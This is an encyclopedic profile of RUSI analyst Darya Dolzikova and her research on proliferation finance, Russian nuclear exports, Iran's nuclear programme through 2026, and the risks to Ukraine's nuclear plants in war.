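# Darya Dolzikova: career and research on nuclear proliferation, nuclear safety in war and deterrence

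## Career and research on proliferation finance, sanctions and nuclear trade

Darya Dolzikova is a Senior Research Fellow in the Proliferation and Nuclear Policy programme at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. RUSI lists Iran's nuclear programme and military threats to nuclear facilities as her particular areas of expertise. She has also written on sanctions and on Russia's role in global nuclear supply chains. According to her profile at the European Leadership Network, a think tank on European security, she has more recently become interested in the role of British nuclear weapons in European and North Atlantic security.

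The Duke of Wellington founded RUSI in 1831. It is a registered charity, with income from members, research, publications and conferences. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European research institutes, RUSI's Proliferation and Nuclear Policy team studies deterrence, the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, the security side of civil nuclear power, and chemical and biological weapons. The team publishes some of its analysis and shares the rest privately with officials and parliamentarians. It also hosts the UK Project on Nuclear Issues, which brings newcomers into the field.

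### Education and career

Dolzikova has a Bachelor of Social Science in International Studies and Modern Languages from the University of Ottawa and an MA in Security Studies from Georgetown University in Washington. Before joining RUSI, she managed government relations and policy development at Canada's national aerospace industry association. She had also worked in due diligence and on defence-related issues in Canada's Parliament. Her RUSI profile does not give dates for these jobs.

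She was writing for RUSI by 2019. A profile at ACAMS, a membership body for specialists in financial crime, lists her as a Research Analyst and credits her with a study published in April 2020, so she probably held that post around then. She was a Research Fellow by April 2023, when RUSI used that title in *West scrambles as Putin reveals his energy war trump card*, a notice of a Telegraph article that quoted her. Her March 2024 report, *Power Plays*, gives the same title. She later became a Senior Research Fellow.

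### How a sanctioned programme gets its money

Nonproliferation uses treaties, inspections, export controls and diplomacy to stop more states or groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. Counterproliferation is action against a particular weapons programme, from sanctions to military strikes. Much of Dolzikova's work around 2019 and 2020 dealt with proliferation finance, which means raising, moving or providing money that supports a programme for weapons of mass destruction. She focused mainly on North Korea but has also studied Iran's evasion of sanctions.

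In *Southern Stratagem*, their 2020 study of North Korean activity in Africa, Dolzikova and Joshi count both the purchase of missile parts and money that goes to the organisations behind a weapons programme as proliferation finance. UN sanctions on North Korea are similarly broad. According to RUSI's *Finding (Good) Reasons to Comply*, they ban almost all economic dealings with North Korean entities, partly to change the government's behaviour and partly to keep cash from its weapons programme. A contract to construct a public building can therefore breach them, even if nobody on the site is involved with missiles.

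A programme in this position first has to raise foreign currency. It can do this by selling arms, repairing other countries' military equipment, taking on construction work or stealing. Security on Screen's *A quick review of the 2024 US National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* describes thefts and ransomware attacks on financial institutions, including firms that deal in virtual assets such as cryptocurrency.

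The programme next has to hide its identity, because a seller or bank that saw the real customer's name would refuse the business. It therefore works through a company with a different name, often in a third country. The Sentry's *Overt Affairs* (2020), an investigation in the Democratic Republic of Congo, follows two North Korean nationals through the stages. In January 2018 they obtained single-entry, non-business visas from the Congolese embassy in Cameroon. The next month they began registering a company. They opened a bank account, met senior politicians and worked on public building projects, in apparent breach of UN, EU and US sanctions.

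The front company then orders goods from a manufacturer or distributor and pays by ordinary bank transfer. A freight firm ships them, perhaps through another country. Many of the goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so the invoice and cargo need not look strange.

Each stage leaves a record. In the Congolese case, visa records showed that the two men had not come on business visas, and a company registry then received their papers. The bank was best placed to connect this information because it could ask who owned the company and who was paying it. A bank that only compares customers' names with a sanctions list will miss a new front company. RUSI's *Institutional Proliferation Finance Risk Assessment Guide* therefore gives banks the larger task of spotting suspicious activity, alerting the authorities and freezing assets. The Center for a New American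 Security, a Washington think tank, had proposed a points system for this task, which banks could use to score their customers and their own business, and had listed warning signs (CNAS 2018).

### Southern and eastern Africa, and the national risk assessment

Dolzikova and her co-author Anagha Joshi, a RUSI associate fellow, applied this thinking to 18 countries, from Ethiopia to South Africa, that belong to a regional anti-money-laundering body. They assessed the threat from North Korea and the gaps in each country's defences, and collected examples of good practice that neighbours could copy.

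Angola is one of the 18, and a separate RUSI article, *North Korea's Diplomatic Sanctions-Busting Network Adapts to Changing Times*, describes its case in unusual detail. Two North Korean diplomats at the embassy in Luanda also represented Green Pine Associated Corporation, an arms dealer. Between 2014 and 2016 they travelled several times to Sri Lanka to discuss refurbishing naval patrol vessels. One of them also negotiated contracts for the Angolan navy's patrol boats, found the parts and oversaw the work. Meanwhile, Mansudae Overseas Projects, a company under UN sanctions, took on 56 construction projects. With embassy cover and a government customer, the boat work needed no front company and would have been hard for a bank to detect. The host state could have detected it easily had it wanted to.

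In 2019 Dolzikova published *Guide to Conducting a National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* with Joshi and Emil Dall, a sanctions specialist. The guide offers governments a template for identifying their proliferation finance risks and acting on them. RUSI calls it the first of its kind, and updated it in 2024.

In July 2020, when RUSI launched a training exercise on the subject, Dall told Wired-Gov that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental standard-setter on financial crime, had proposed making such assessments mandatory. Dall also said they differ from the assessments governments already made for money laundering and terrorist finance. One difference is that a money launderer hides where funds came from, while a procurement network may start with legitimate money and needs to hide where it is going.

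FATF's *Guidance on Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment and Mitigation* (2021) follows a familiar sequence. The government sets the scope, plans the work and names the agencies that will do it. It identifies the threats (who might use the country, and for what) and the vulnerabilities (which banks, ports, company rules or trades would let them). It then analyses the risks, decides which to tackle first, and repeats the exercise as conditions change. Chambers' *The FATF and proliferation financing risk* highlights the guidance's warning, important for small states, that a country with no known cases may still face a serious risk because it may not have looked for them. HM Treasury published Britain's *National risk assessment of proliferation financing* in September 2021.

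North Korea also sells weapons, which brings in money and spreads the technology. *Profiting From Proliferation?* (Salisbury and Dolzikova, 2023), published three months after Kim Jong-un met Vladimir Putin, examined which missile and nuclear technology Pyongyang might sell and who might buy it. Russia then fired North Korean missiles at Ukraine. In RUSI's *How the Ukraine War Is Aiding North Korea's Illicit-Arms Business* (2024), Dolzikova commented that hesitant customers would conclude that Russia was unlikely to intercept shipments or support punishing buyers at the UN, and that the missiles might work better than people had thought.

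Enforcement of the sanctions has since weakened. The UN Panel of Experts, which used to document breaches, no longer exists. Her RUSI colleagues Crawford, Saiz Erausquin and Pawlus (2026) argue in *Evaluating Russian support for North Korea's nuclear weapons* that Russian technology and money could help North Korea enlarge its arsenal and escape monitoring.

### Western parts in Russian weapons

Dolzikova's RUSI profile lists two well-known investigations of Russian arms, *Silicon Lifeline* and *The Orlan Complex*, under "Additional publications", but she is not a named author of either. Six people wrote *Silicon Lifeline* and seven wrote *The Orlan Complex*, whose acknowledgements do not mention her. Credit for the findings therefore belongs to her colleagues. Her own papers on nuclear trade rely on customs records similar to those used in the two investigations.

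For *Silicon Lifeline*, Byrne, Somerville and colleagues inspected Russian equipment that Ukrainian forces had captured or that Russia had fired at them. They found at least 450 types of foreign-made electronic component in 27 weapons systems (RUSI, *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics*, 2022). American companies appear to have made 317 of these types (Euromaidan Press, *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine*, 2022). This does not show that the companies broke the law, since a part may have left its maker legally and then changed hands several times.

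In *The Orlan Complex*, Byrne, Watling and colleagues (2022) then traced how the parts reached the makers of the Orlan-10, a drone that finds targets for Russian artillery. They matched components from wrecked drones with shipment records, court papers and Russian company filings, and used financial records that Reuters and the Russian outlet iStories had obtained.

The drone's maker, the Special Technology Centre in St Petersburg, has been under US sanctions since December 2016. It does not appear to import foreign parts itself, but bank records show that it paid tens of millions of dollars to SMT-iLogic, another St Petersburg company, which does import them. Two of the drone maker's shareholders had helped to found SMT-iLogic and stopped appearing in its official records in August 2017. SMT-iLogic's address was in the same building as a former subsidiary of the drone maker, and one of its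 remaining shareholders shared patents with the drone's inventors.

SMT-iLogic in turn bought from small distributors abroad. Between October 2020 and February 2022, one in Florida sent SMT-iLogic and a second St Petersburg buyer over 1,300 miniature computers of a model found inside an Orlan-10. US prosecutors charged the distributor's owner in 2022. SMT-iLogic's largest supplier that year was Asia Pacific Links of Hong Kong, which provided a quarter of its imports. Asia Pacific Links had shipped over $10 million of microelectronics to Russian companies from 2019 to 2021, and it shipped over $9 million to the same two buyers in little more than half a year of war.

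The investigators found the network through shared founders, a shared address and exporters that sold to almost nobody else. They had to compare company, payment and shipping records, which a single bank or customs office seldom does. The bank records were not public, but the work required no secret intelligence. One limit of the evidence is that the team assumed most of the parts were genuine. Internal Russian assessments gave this assumption some support, but counterfeit chips are common.

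### Reactors and enriched uranium

Russia's nuclear exports pose a different problem, because most of the trade is legal. Rosatom, the state corporation with a monopoly over the Russian nuclear industry, builds reactors abroad, makes fuel for them and enriches uranium for foreign customers. For *Atoms for Sale*, Dolzikova (2023) reviewed Russian customs records with Bloomberg and found exports of just over $1 billion between March and December 2022. Sales to some European countries had fallen, while those to China, Hungary, Turkey and India had risen over the year. The increase in sales to China was apparently due to fuel for one new reactor.

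She was cautious about what this proved because the records covered only four years and missed some destinations, including Iran. Their values also fluctuated, since a single delivery of fuel can be worth a great deal. She compared them with a second commercial dataset, which confirmed the general trends but ended in June 2022. In RUSI's *Russia's Grip on Nuclear-Power Trade Is Only Getting Stronger* (2023), she interpreted the data to mean that Russia was prioritising markets that might be reluctant to impose sanctions.

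*Power Plays* followed in March 2024 and covered uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapons need about 90%. Four companies do almost all commercial enrichment: Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, the French company Orano and the British-Dutch-German company Urenco. Enrichment is measured in separative work units. In 2022 Russia had 44% of the world's enrichment capacity and supplied 30% of the units delivered to EU utilities and 24% of those bought by American ones.

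Russia does not publish its exports of enriched uranium, so Dolzikova inferred them from other countries' import records. She also interviewed 14 experts to test other explanations for the patterns in the data. Her figures from the two papers should be read alongside their sources.

| Paper | Period | Goods | Records | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Atoms for Sale* | March–December 2022 | Fuel, reactors and parts, natural and enriched uranium | Russian customs data from a commercial provider | Just over $1 billion |
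| *Power Plays* | 2021 | Mostly enriched uranium | Importers' reports to the UN | $1.29 billion |
| *Power Plays* | 2022 | Mostly enriched uranium | Importers' reports to the UN | $2.03 billion |
| *Power Plays* | 2023 | Enriched uranium | National, EU, UN and commercial data | $2.7 billion |

The later paper covers fewer goods but gives about twice the value for 2022. Two extra months cannot easily account for the difference, and gaps in the Russian customs data probably explain part of it. The import figures, by contrast, overstate Rosatom's income, because some American customers pay only for enrichment and send an equivalent amount of natural uranium back to Russia, while customs officers record the value of the whole product. Uranium prices also rose, so Dolzikova checked weights as well as values. The rise after 2021 looks real, but Rosatom's exact income remains uncertain.

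### Why the trade is hard to sanction

A nuclear power station ties its owner to a supplier for decades. Even a well-planned one takes about 11 or 12 years to build and commission, after negotiations that can also be long. It then needs fuel and spare parts made for its design. A country has to license any new fuel supplier, which takes five years or more, according to a former engineer at the American company Westinghouse. Dolzikova spoke of "very, very long-term contracts" in RUSI's *Russia is earning billions selling nuclear fuel to the West* (2024). Ukraine, Czechia and Bulgaria had nevertheless begun to switch fuel suppliers.

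Experts disagree about how much an abrupt cut in Russian supplies would hurt. Urenco's leadership said the company could replace Russian supplies to the United States. Centrus, an American broker whose largest supplier is Russian, reported that its other sources would not be enough. Western plants had 25,400 tonnes of separative work capacity in 2022, and three expansions due to start between 2025 and 2028 will add about 16%. Chemical conversion, which uranium must go through before enrichment, is also a bottleneck, and Russia is strong in that too.

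A ban also risks moving the trade without shrinking it, which Dolzikova calls displacement. China, for example, could buy Russian enriched uranium for its own reactors and export the Chinese product that this frees up. China's imports from Russia rose after 2022, as did its exports, mainly to the United States. A 1992 agreement with Russia that limits US imports also prohibits such swaps, but American officials had no good way to detect them. Dolzikova considered stockpiling and growing domestic demand as other explanations for the rise in China's imports, and concluded that public data could not show whether displacement was happening. She was equally cautious about France, whose growing imports from Russia might have been going to stockpiles, its own reactors or other European users.

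Dolzikova therefore recommends that Western governments first pay for more enrichment capacity, then act together to restrict Russian imports and ban swaps, without becoming dependent on China instead. Urenco, which would gain from spending on enrichment capacity, funded the research and supplied data. Dolzikova disclosed this, designed the method without the company's input, checked its data against public sources and sent the report to two independent reviewers. These steps guard against bias in the trade figures more than in the choice of recommendations, though the case for governments acting together does not depend on who enriches the uranium.

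The American import ban, still a bill when she discussed it, became law in May 2024 and allows waivers until the start of 2028. Britain, the United States and others had already sanctioned some Rosatom executives and subsidiaries. Hungary had said it would veto EU sanctions on the sector. Dolzikova told the Telegraph that the sums at stake are small compared with Russia's oil and gas income. That might make them easier to dismiss.

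Rosatom's building programme abroad has survived four years of war. It had at least 20 reactors under active construction in seven countries in February 2026, according to *The Geopolitics of Russia's Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026), from Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), questions Rosatom's claim to nearly 90% of the export market, because the company has agreements for 22 reactors while 60 to 70 are under construction worldwide. The comparison is a little unfair, since the world total includes reactors that countries build for themselves. On either count, Rosatom was still the leading exporter in March 2026, as bne IntelliNews reported in *Russia's nuclear exports a flourishing geopolitical asset* (2026). Under the build-own-operate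 model that Rosatom promotes, the finished plant in the customer's country effectively remains Russian property.

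## Iran's nuclear programme

Iran is one of Rosatom's customers. Russia has worked on the Bushehr nuclear power station since the 1990s and supplies its fuel. In *Russia, the Iran Nuclear Programme, and the Degradation of Non-proliferation Norms*, Dolzikova (2025) thought the project unlikely to give Iran expertise or material it lacked. In Hudson Institute's *After Midnight Hammer*, the former weapons inspector David Albright said that Iran could not enrich enough uranium for even one Bushehr reactor. Dolzikova has paid much more attention to Iran's own enrichment plants, because the uranium they enrich could be used in a weapon.

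### What she assesses

In *The Nuclear Question*, a comment from June 2026, Dolzikova listed the points that an agreement with Iran would have to settle. They include how much uranium Iran may enrich and keep, the level of enrichment allowed, and which centrifuges (the spinning machines that separate the isotopes) it may use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material, would also need a way to check that Iran was complying.

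Satellite images show neither the centrifuges nor the uranium, as Dolzikova pointed out in RUSI's *Darya Dolzikova Explains Iran's Nuclear Capability on Times Radio* (2026). Without inspectors, outsiders have to rely on intelligence from inside Iran.

She also asks whether Iran's leaders want a weapon. In RUSI's *Iran Doesn't Have Nuclear Weapons Yet. Israel Might Push Them Closer* (2024), she treats the political decision to build one as no less critical than the technical ability to do so. The evidence of intent is thinner than the evidence of capability, and she mostly infers intent from officials' statements, Iran's reactions to pressure and the threats the country faces.

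### From 60% to a weapon

When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA estimate in The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile likely intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). Enriching uranium from 60% to the weapons-grade level of 90% takes relatively little further work, because an enrichment plant does most of the work while the uranium is still at low enrichment.

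The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its benchmark for the material in one bomb. That is about 28 kg of uranium at 90%. To make P kg of product and W kg of waste from F kg of feed, a plant must perform this much separative work:

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. If the waste contains 0.3%, the formula gives the following results.

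| Enrichment level | Uranium still in process (kg) | Separative work units so far | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,060 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 530 | 3,820 | 71% |
| 20% | 126 | 4,850 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 | 5,230 | 98% |
| 90% | 28 | 5,360 | 100% |

An enrichment plant has to remove about six tonnes of material to produce 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and another 14 kg to bring that uranium to 90%. Leaving a different share of uranium-235 in the waste would change the totals, but nearly all the material would still be removed before the 60% stage. Iran's 440.9 kg of 60% uranium would provide about ten 42 kg portions.

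Iran would still not have a bomb. It kept its highly enriched uranium as a gas in cylinders, according to *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*, an analysis from the Polish institute PISM. Iran would have to recover the cylinders, run the gas through working centrifuges, turn it into metal and shape the metal into a core. It would also need an explosive assembly to set off the core and a warhead that a missile could carry. A crude device might avoid some of this work, and PISM reports that analysts worried about one after June 2025.

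In RUSI's *Will Iran Get the Bomb?* (2025), Dolzikova and Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, also argue that a weapon is different from a credible deterrent. Israel and probably the United States would immediately target an arsenal of nine or ten warheads, a number the two authors call somewhat arbitrary. Iran would need a larger, dispersed force, better air defences, and conventional forces that gave it options short of nuclear use. It would also have to decide who controls the weapons and who may order their launch.

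### The 2015 agreement and the years after it

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It capped Iran's enriched uranium at 300 kg. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In January 2019 European governments set up a trading channel, INSTEX, to help companies do business with Iran despite those sanctions. INSTEX had not handled any transactions by June, when an Iranian official announced that the country would pass the 300 kg limit within ten days.

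In *How Europe could stop the march to war with Iran*, published in Prospect that month, Dolzikova advised European governments not to let this deadline rush them. The IAEA's latest report had found Iran in compliance, and the next was due in August. If Iran broke the limit, inspectors would detect it, and the agreement's dispute procedure would take far longer than ten days. Europe could use the time to complete an INSTEX transaction and urge Washington to show restraint. She acknowledged that this might not stop Iran from exceeding the limit.

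Iran exceeded it within weeks. Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, triggered the dispute procedure in January 2020, but Iran replied that the American withdrawal already entitled it to stop carrying out its side of the deal, according to Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*. INSTEX completed its first transaction only in March 2020. Dolzikova was right that the procedure could buy time, but Europe did not manage to use that time to give Iran the trade it wanted.

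Later talks to revive the agreement also failed. Dolzikova partly blamed Russia, which in March 2022 demanded that its trade with Iran be exempt from Western sanctions. She also wrote that Russia and China had vetoed four resolutions against Iran at the IAEA since 2022. No country has a veto there, so the two can only have voted against the resolutions.

By 2024 Iran was a threshold state, able to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but without one. Dolzikova said in RUSI's *Iran expands nuclear 'bunker' sparking fears of weapon development* (2024) that she did not think a decision to build one was inevitable. She gave her reasons in July in RUSI's *The Limited Options for Managing the Iranian Nuclear Question*. Iranian officials seemed to think that threshold status protected the country. Iran had reacted mildly to a critical IAEA resolution, and indirect talks with the United States through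 Oman appeared to have slowed parts of the programme. But she thought that further attacks on Iran, or the weakening of its allies, could lead Iran's leaders to reconsider.

Both conditions were soon met. Israel struck Iran again in October 2024, and Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, an Iranian ally, in December. Chatham House's *The fall of Assad has exposed the extent of the damage* (2024) described Tehran as weighing whether a weapon or a deal with Washington would better protect it from Israel.

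Another of her July 2024 judgements has proved less accurate. She considered US strikes highly unlikely unless Iran decided to build a weapon, because of the political damage and the danger of a wider war, but she warned that Washington could give no credible assurance about what Israel would do. In RUSI's *Time is running out to stop Iran's crude nuclear bomb* (April 2025), she again linked the risk of strikes to a decision to build a weapon, which she expected American or Israeli intelligence to detect.

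### The strikes of June 2025

The strikes came without public proof of such a decision. In May the IAEA had reported a growing stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium but no evidence of a systematic weapons programme, according to PBS's *Strike on Iran*. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors check nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day, citing its own intelligence.

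In *Darya Dolzikova comments on the Israeli strikes on Iran*, Dolzikova inferred from the targets that Israel wanted to do serious damage, not just send a signal. Israel had hit the main enrichment plant at Natanz and killed senior scientists. She thought it was too early to judge the result because Israel had not yet hit the better protected plant at Fordow.

The United States then bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In comments that RUSI published afterwards, Dolzikova said serious damage at Fordow would be a significant blow, because the plant produced 60% enriched uranium more efficiently than Natanz. She did not know the extent of the damage, but she was confident that force could only "roll back the programme by degrees", since Iran would keep its expertise and perhaps some secret sites. She also thought Iran had almost certainly moved its highly enriched uranium to hardened and undisclosed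 locations.

That last judgement now looks only partly right. In March 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that a large share of the uranium enriched to 60% had been in tunnels at Isfahan and was probably still there. The National puts the share at almost half, and PISM puts it at more than half. The tunnels were hardened, but Isfahan was a known nuclear site.

She had also called Iran's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) a real possibility. In early July, Iran took the lesser step of suspending cooperation with the IAEA by law. Its leaders claimed that the agency's reporting had paved the way for the attacks. Dolzikova rejected this in RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*. She wrote that the board's vote was political, but that the concerns in the report came from technical work under several directors general.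 She had more sympathy for President Pezeshkian's question about what guarantee Iran would have against another attack if it cooperated. Inspections had done little to protect Iran's facilities, and she doubted that full openness would have prevented the strikes.

### The return of UN sanctions

The JCPOA had a procedure called snapback for restoring the UN sanctions it had lifted. A participant could complain to the Security Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. Snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, according to Just Security's *Iran Sanctions Snapback Q&A*.

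Dolzikova became more willing to support restoring sanctions on Iran as the deadline for doing so approached. In July 2024 she favoured threatening to restore them but warned that doing so might drive Iran from the NPT. By April 2025 she supported restoring them if Iran did not take meaningful steps first. The E3 started the procedure in August and offered a six-month extension if Iran met conditions that included full access for inspectors, as the Italian institute IAI noted. The sanctions returned at the end of September.

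In RUSI's *Snapback*, Dolzikova predicted that the UN measures would have a modest economic effect. American sanctions already kept most banks and companies away from Iran, and Russia and China disputed the legality of the UN measures and would probably ignore them. She was more worried about the damage to the Security Council. As far as she could establish, no permanent member had ever refused outright to accept the result of a Council vote.

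Iran was by then admitting some inspectors, but on negotiated terms. Dolzikova argued that the safeguards agreement did not allow such terms, and that a special arrangement for Iran would encourage other states to ask for one. Iran did not act on its threat to leave the NPT in the way she had feared. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that it was still committed to resuming its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

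### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran*, published the same day, Dolzikova and Savill could not yet say what the attack had done to the nuclear programme. That would depend on whether the strikes had hit the surviving uranium and centrifuges. They doubted that regime change would solve the problem, because the programme had begun under the Shah and outlasted the 1979 revolution. They also saw no clear American strategy for ending the nuclear threat. The Islamic Republic survived the war under a new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei.

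Pakistan helped to arrange a ceasefire in April, and the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes its nuclear terms. Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed that, at a minimum, the enriched uranium would be diluted inside Iran under IAEA supervision, and they left enrichment to a final deal. They gave themselves 60 days to reach that deal, with an option to extend the talks. The United States pledged to end all its sanctions.

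Dolzikova thought Iran's promise to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme was far too vague, because nobody outside the country knew what the status quo was. She wanted the IAEA to establish the facts first, and would have preferred an explicit halt to enrichment during the talks. The memorandum did not provide for systematic inspections. She also doubted that Washington could lift sanctions that it had imposed over human rights and terrorism as well as the nuclear programme.

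Fighting resumed within two weeks, but the talks continued. Vice President JD Vance reported good progress on nuclear matters, while Iran's foreign ministry said the two sides had not discussed details. In July, Russia's foreign ministry expressed concern about a reported attack on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant, according to *Москва забринута због напада на нуклеарку у Ирану* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Србија. In September, the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran, which Press TV's *Russia slams IAEA board's 'disgraceful' resolution against Iran* (2026) covered from Iran's perspective.

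By late November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. The 440.9 kg figure therefore describes the stockpile as of 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that the IAEA cannot establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location. The agency has also not seen inside another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's growing concern about it.

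Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran said it could not discuss monitoring under threat of attack. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief also refused to send enriched uranium abroad under any deal. By then the IAEA was asking for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This approach is uncomfortably close to the negotiated access Dolzikova had warned against, though the agency may have had little choice.

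### Did the strikes make a weapon less likely?

Albright makes a strong case that the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon. Building one requires many facilities and people, and in June 2026 he told Iran International that the strikes had destroyed about ten weapons-related sites and killed many scientists and engineers. He estimated that before the strikes Iran could have built one weapon within months and several within six months to a year, but that afterwards it would need at least a year even to try, with much less certainty of success. Shine (2025) also judged in *Iran's Strategic Nuclear Dilemma* that the programme had suffered a severe blow.

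Official estimates varied more widely. The Pentagon and Israeli officials spoke of a delay of up to two years, while another US intelligence assessment suggested that enrichment could restart within months. The estimates differed partly because restarting a few centrifuges is much easier than rebuilding a programme. Albright also had reservations about uranium buried at Natanz and Isfahan, and about an underground site near Natanz called Pickaxe Mountain. Dolzikova had raised the site in June 2025 under its Persian name, Kolang Gaz La.

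On the other side of the argument, Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude from the attacks of 2025 and 2026 that neither restraint nor talks would keep the country safe. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iran probably developed its programme partly to have the option of a weapon, which its enemies would then have to take into account. But until Iran used that option, they could still attack. They did so in 2025, while Iran was a member of the NPT with facilities under safeguards, and again in 2026, after weeks of diplomacy.

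Dolzikova and Savill wrote in August 2025 that the strikes had reduced Iran's capability but probably strengthened its reasons to want a weapon. In 2026 she told Bloomberg that the conflict had "complicated things by changing the strategic thinking in Iran", and that she had seen no credible damage assessments (RUSI's *Trump's hunt for Iran's uranium*). She has not said which effect is larger. She still does not think a weapon would be a good idea for Iran, because rushing to build a few warheads would invite another attack before they could deter anyone. She and Savill recommended that the United States and the E3 explain this to Tehran while offering a diplomatic way out.

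There is stronger evidence that Iran's nuclear programme was delayed than that Iran changed its mind, because the damage is physical, though its extent is disputed. Claims about Iran's intentions are inferred from its situation. The weakened programme could still be more dangerous than before if Iran has kept the uranium and now wants to use it. Inspectors cannot currently check the uranium.

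## Military attacks on nuclear facilities

Dolzikova had been studying attacks on nuclear sites for more than two years when Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. She began with Ukraine, where Russian troops seized Chornobyl, the site of the 1986 disaster, on the first day of the full-scale invasion in February 2022. About a week later they took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in the first direct attack by an army on a working nuclear power plant.

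In *Dangerous Targets* (2023), Dolzikova and Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, assessed the dangers at these two sites and at Ukraine's other plants. They interviewed plant staff, officials and soldiers, many of them in Ukraine in March 2023, and drew on inspections of nuclear sites the previous summer. They found that the National Guard units at the plants had prepared mainly for terrorists, thieves and saboteurs. A senior officer at Chornobyl told them that "we were facing down a Blitzkrieg with pistols". The units' preparation was largely in line with international standards, which leave defence against an invading army to the state.

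### How a plant can fail without a direct hit

Dolzikova and Watling thought another disaster on the scale of Chornobyl in 1986 unlikely. Ukraine's working reactors have a safer design and stand inside reinforced structures that, under IAEA standards, must withstand an aircraft crash. Most of the artillery shells fired in the war are designed to kill soldiers with fragments and would do little damage to such a building. An attacker would probably need several hits with heavy or armour-piercing weapons to reach a reactor core, which could hardly happen by accident.

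They were more worried about electricity and water. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive substances in the fuel continue to decay. Pumps circulate water through the core, and a heat exchange system carries the heat away. If the electricity fails, the pumps stop, the water around the fuel eventually boils away, and the fuel can melt. Its zirconium casing also reacts with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode. This happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, after an earthquake cut off the external power supply and a tsunami knocked out the emergency generators. More than 100,000 people had to leave the surrounding area.

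How quickly the fuel overheats depends largely on how long the reactor has been off. Each reactor at Zaporizhzhia produces about 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat at full power. Just after shutdown the fuel still gives off about 6% of that, or 180 MW. This falls to about 15 MW after a day and to less than 1 MW after three and a half years. Dolzikova and Watling accepted that the reactors, which had been off for months by early 2023, could probably stay safe for several days without any power.

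The Zaporizhzhia plant had by then lost its external power supply six times, and diesel generators had taken over each time. An outage that began on 20 August 2026 had lasted more than 11 days when World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) reported the IAEA's worries about fuel for the generators. A week later, the plant still had no external power and was running only two generators to save diesel, according to Katola's *Russia burns occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's last-resort generators as everyday power* (2026).

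The Zaporizhzhia plant lost power for the 28th time on 25 November, when its only remaining external line failed. It had four before the war. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported that operators had switched off the pumps that remove heat from the reactors and were cooling only two pools of spent fuel. Temperatures were within safe limits but rising, so the operators would have to restart pumps from time to time.

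The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days. In March 2023 a Ukrainian official had given Dolzikova and Watling a similar figure of about ten days. But the official's figure was based on 18 generators and the IAEA's on two, so the plant may now hold much less fuel.

The two authors also discussed the Kakhovka reservoir, which fed the plant's cooling ponds. Its level fell to 13.8 metres in February 2023, when the head of Ukraine's nuclear operator said 12.8 metres would be an emergency. It recovered by April, but Russian forces blew up the dam in June. The plant now has enough water only for cold shutdown, according to Ukrinform's *Russian false flag sabotage behind power outages at Zaporizhzhia NPP*. In cold shutdown the chain reaction has stopped and the coolant is below boiling point. All six reactors are in this state, which gives operators much more time to deal with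 an outage than they would have if the reactors were restarted.

Staffing was another concern. The plant had between 10,000 and 11,000 employees before the invasion and reportedly about 3,000 by the start of 2023. Russian forces had detained some employees, and those who stayed were working longer hours under conflicting instructions. Dolzikova and Watling acknowledged that 3,000 might technically be enough for a plant that was not generating electricity, but they thought exhausted and frightened staff were more likely to make mistakes.

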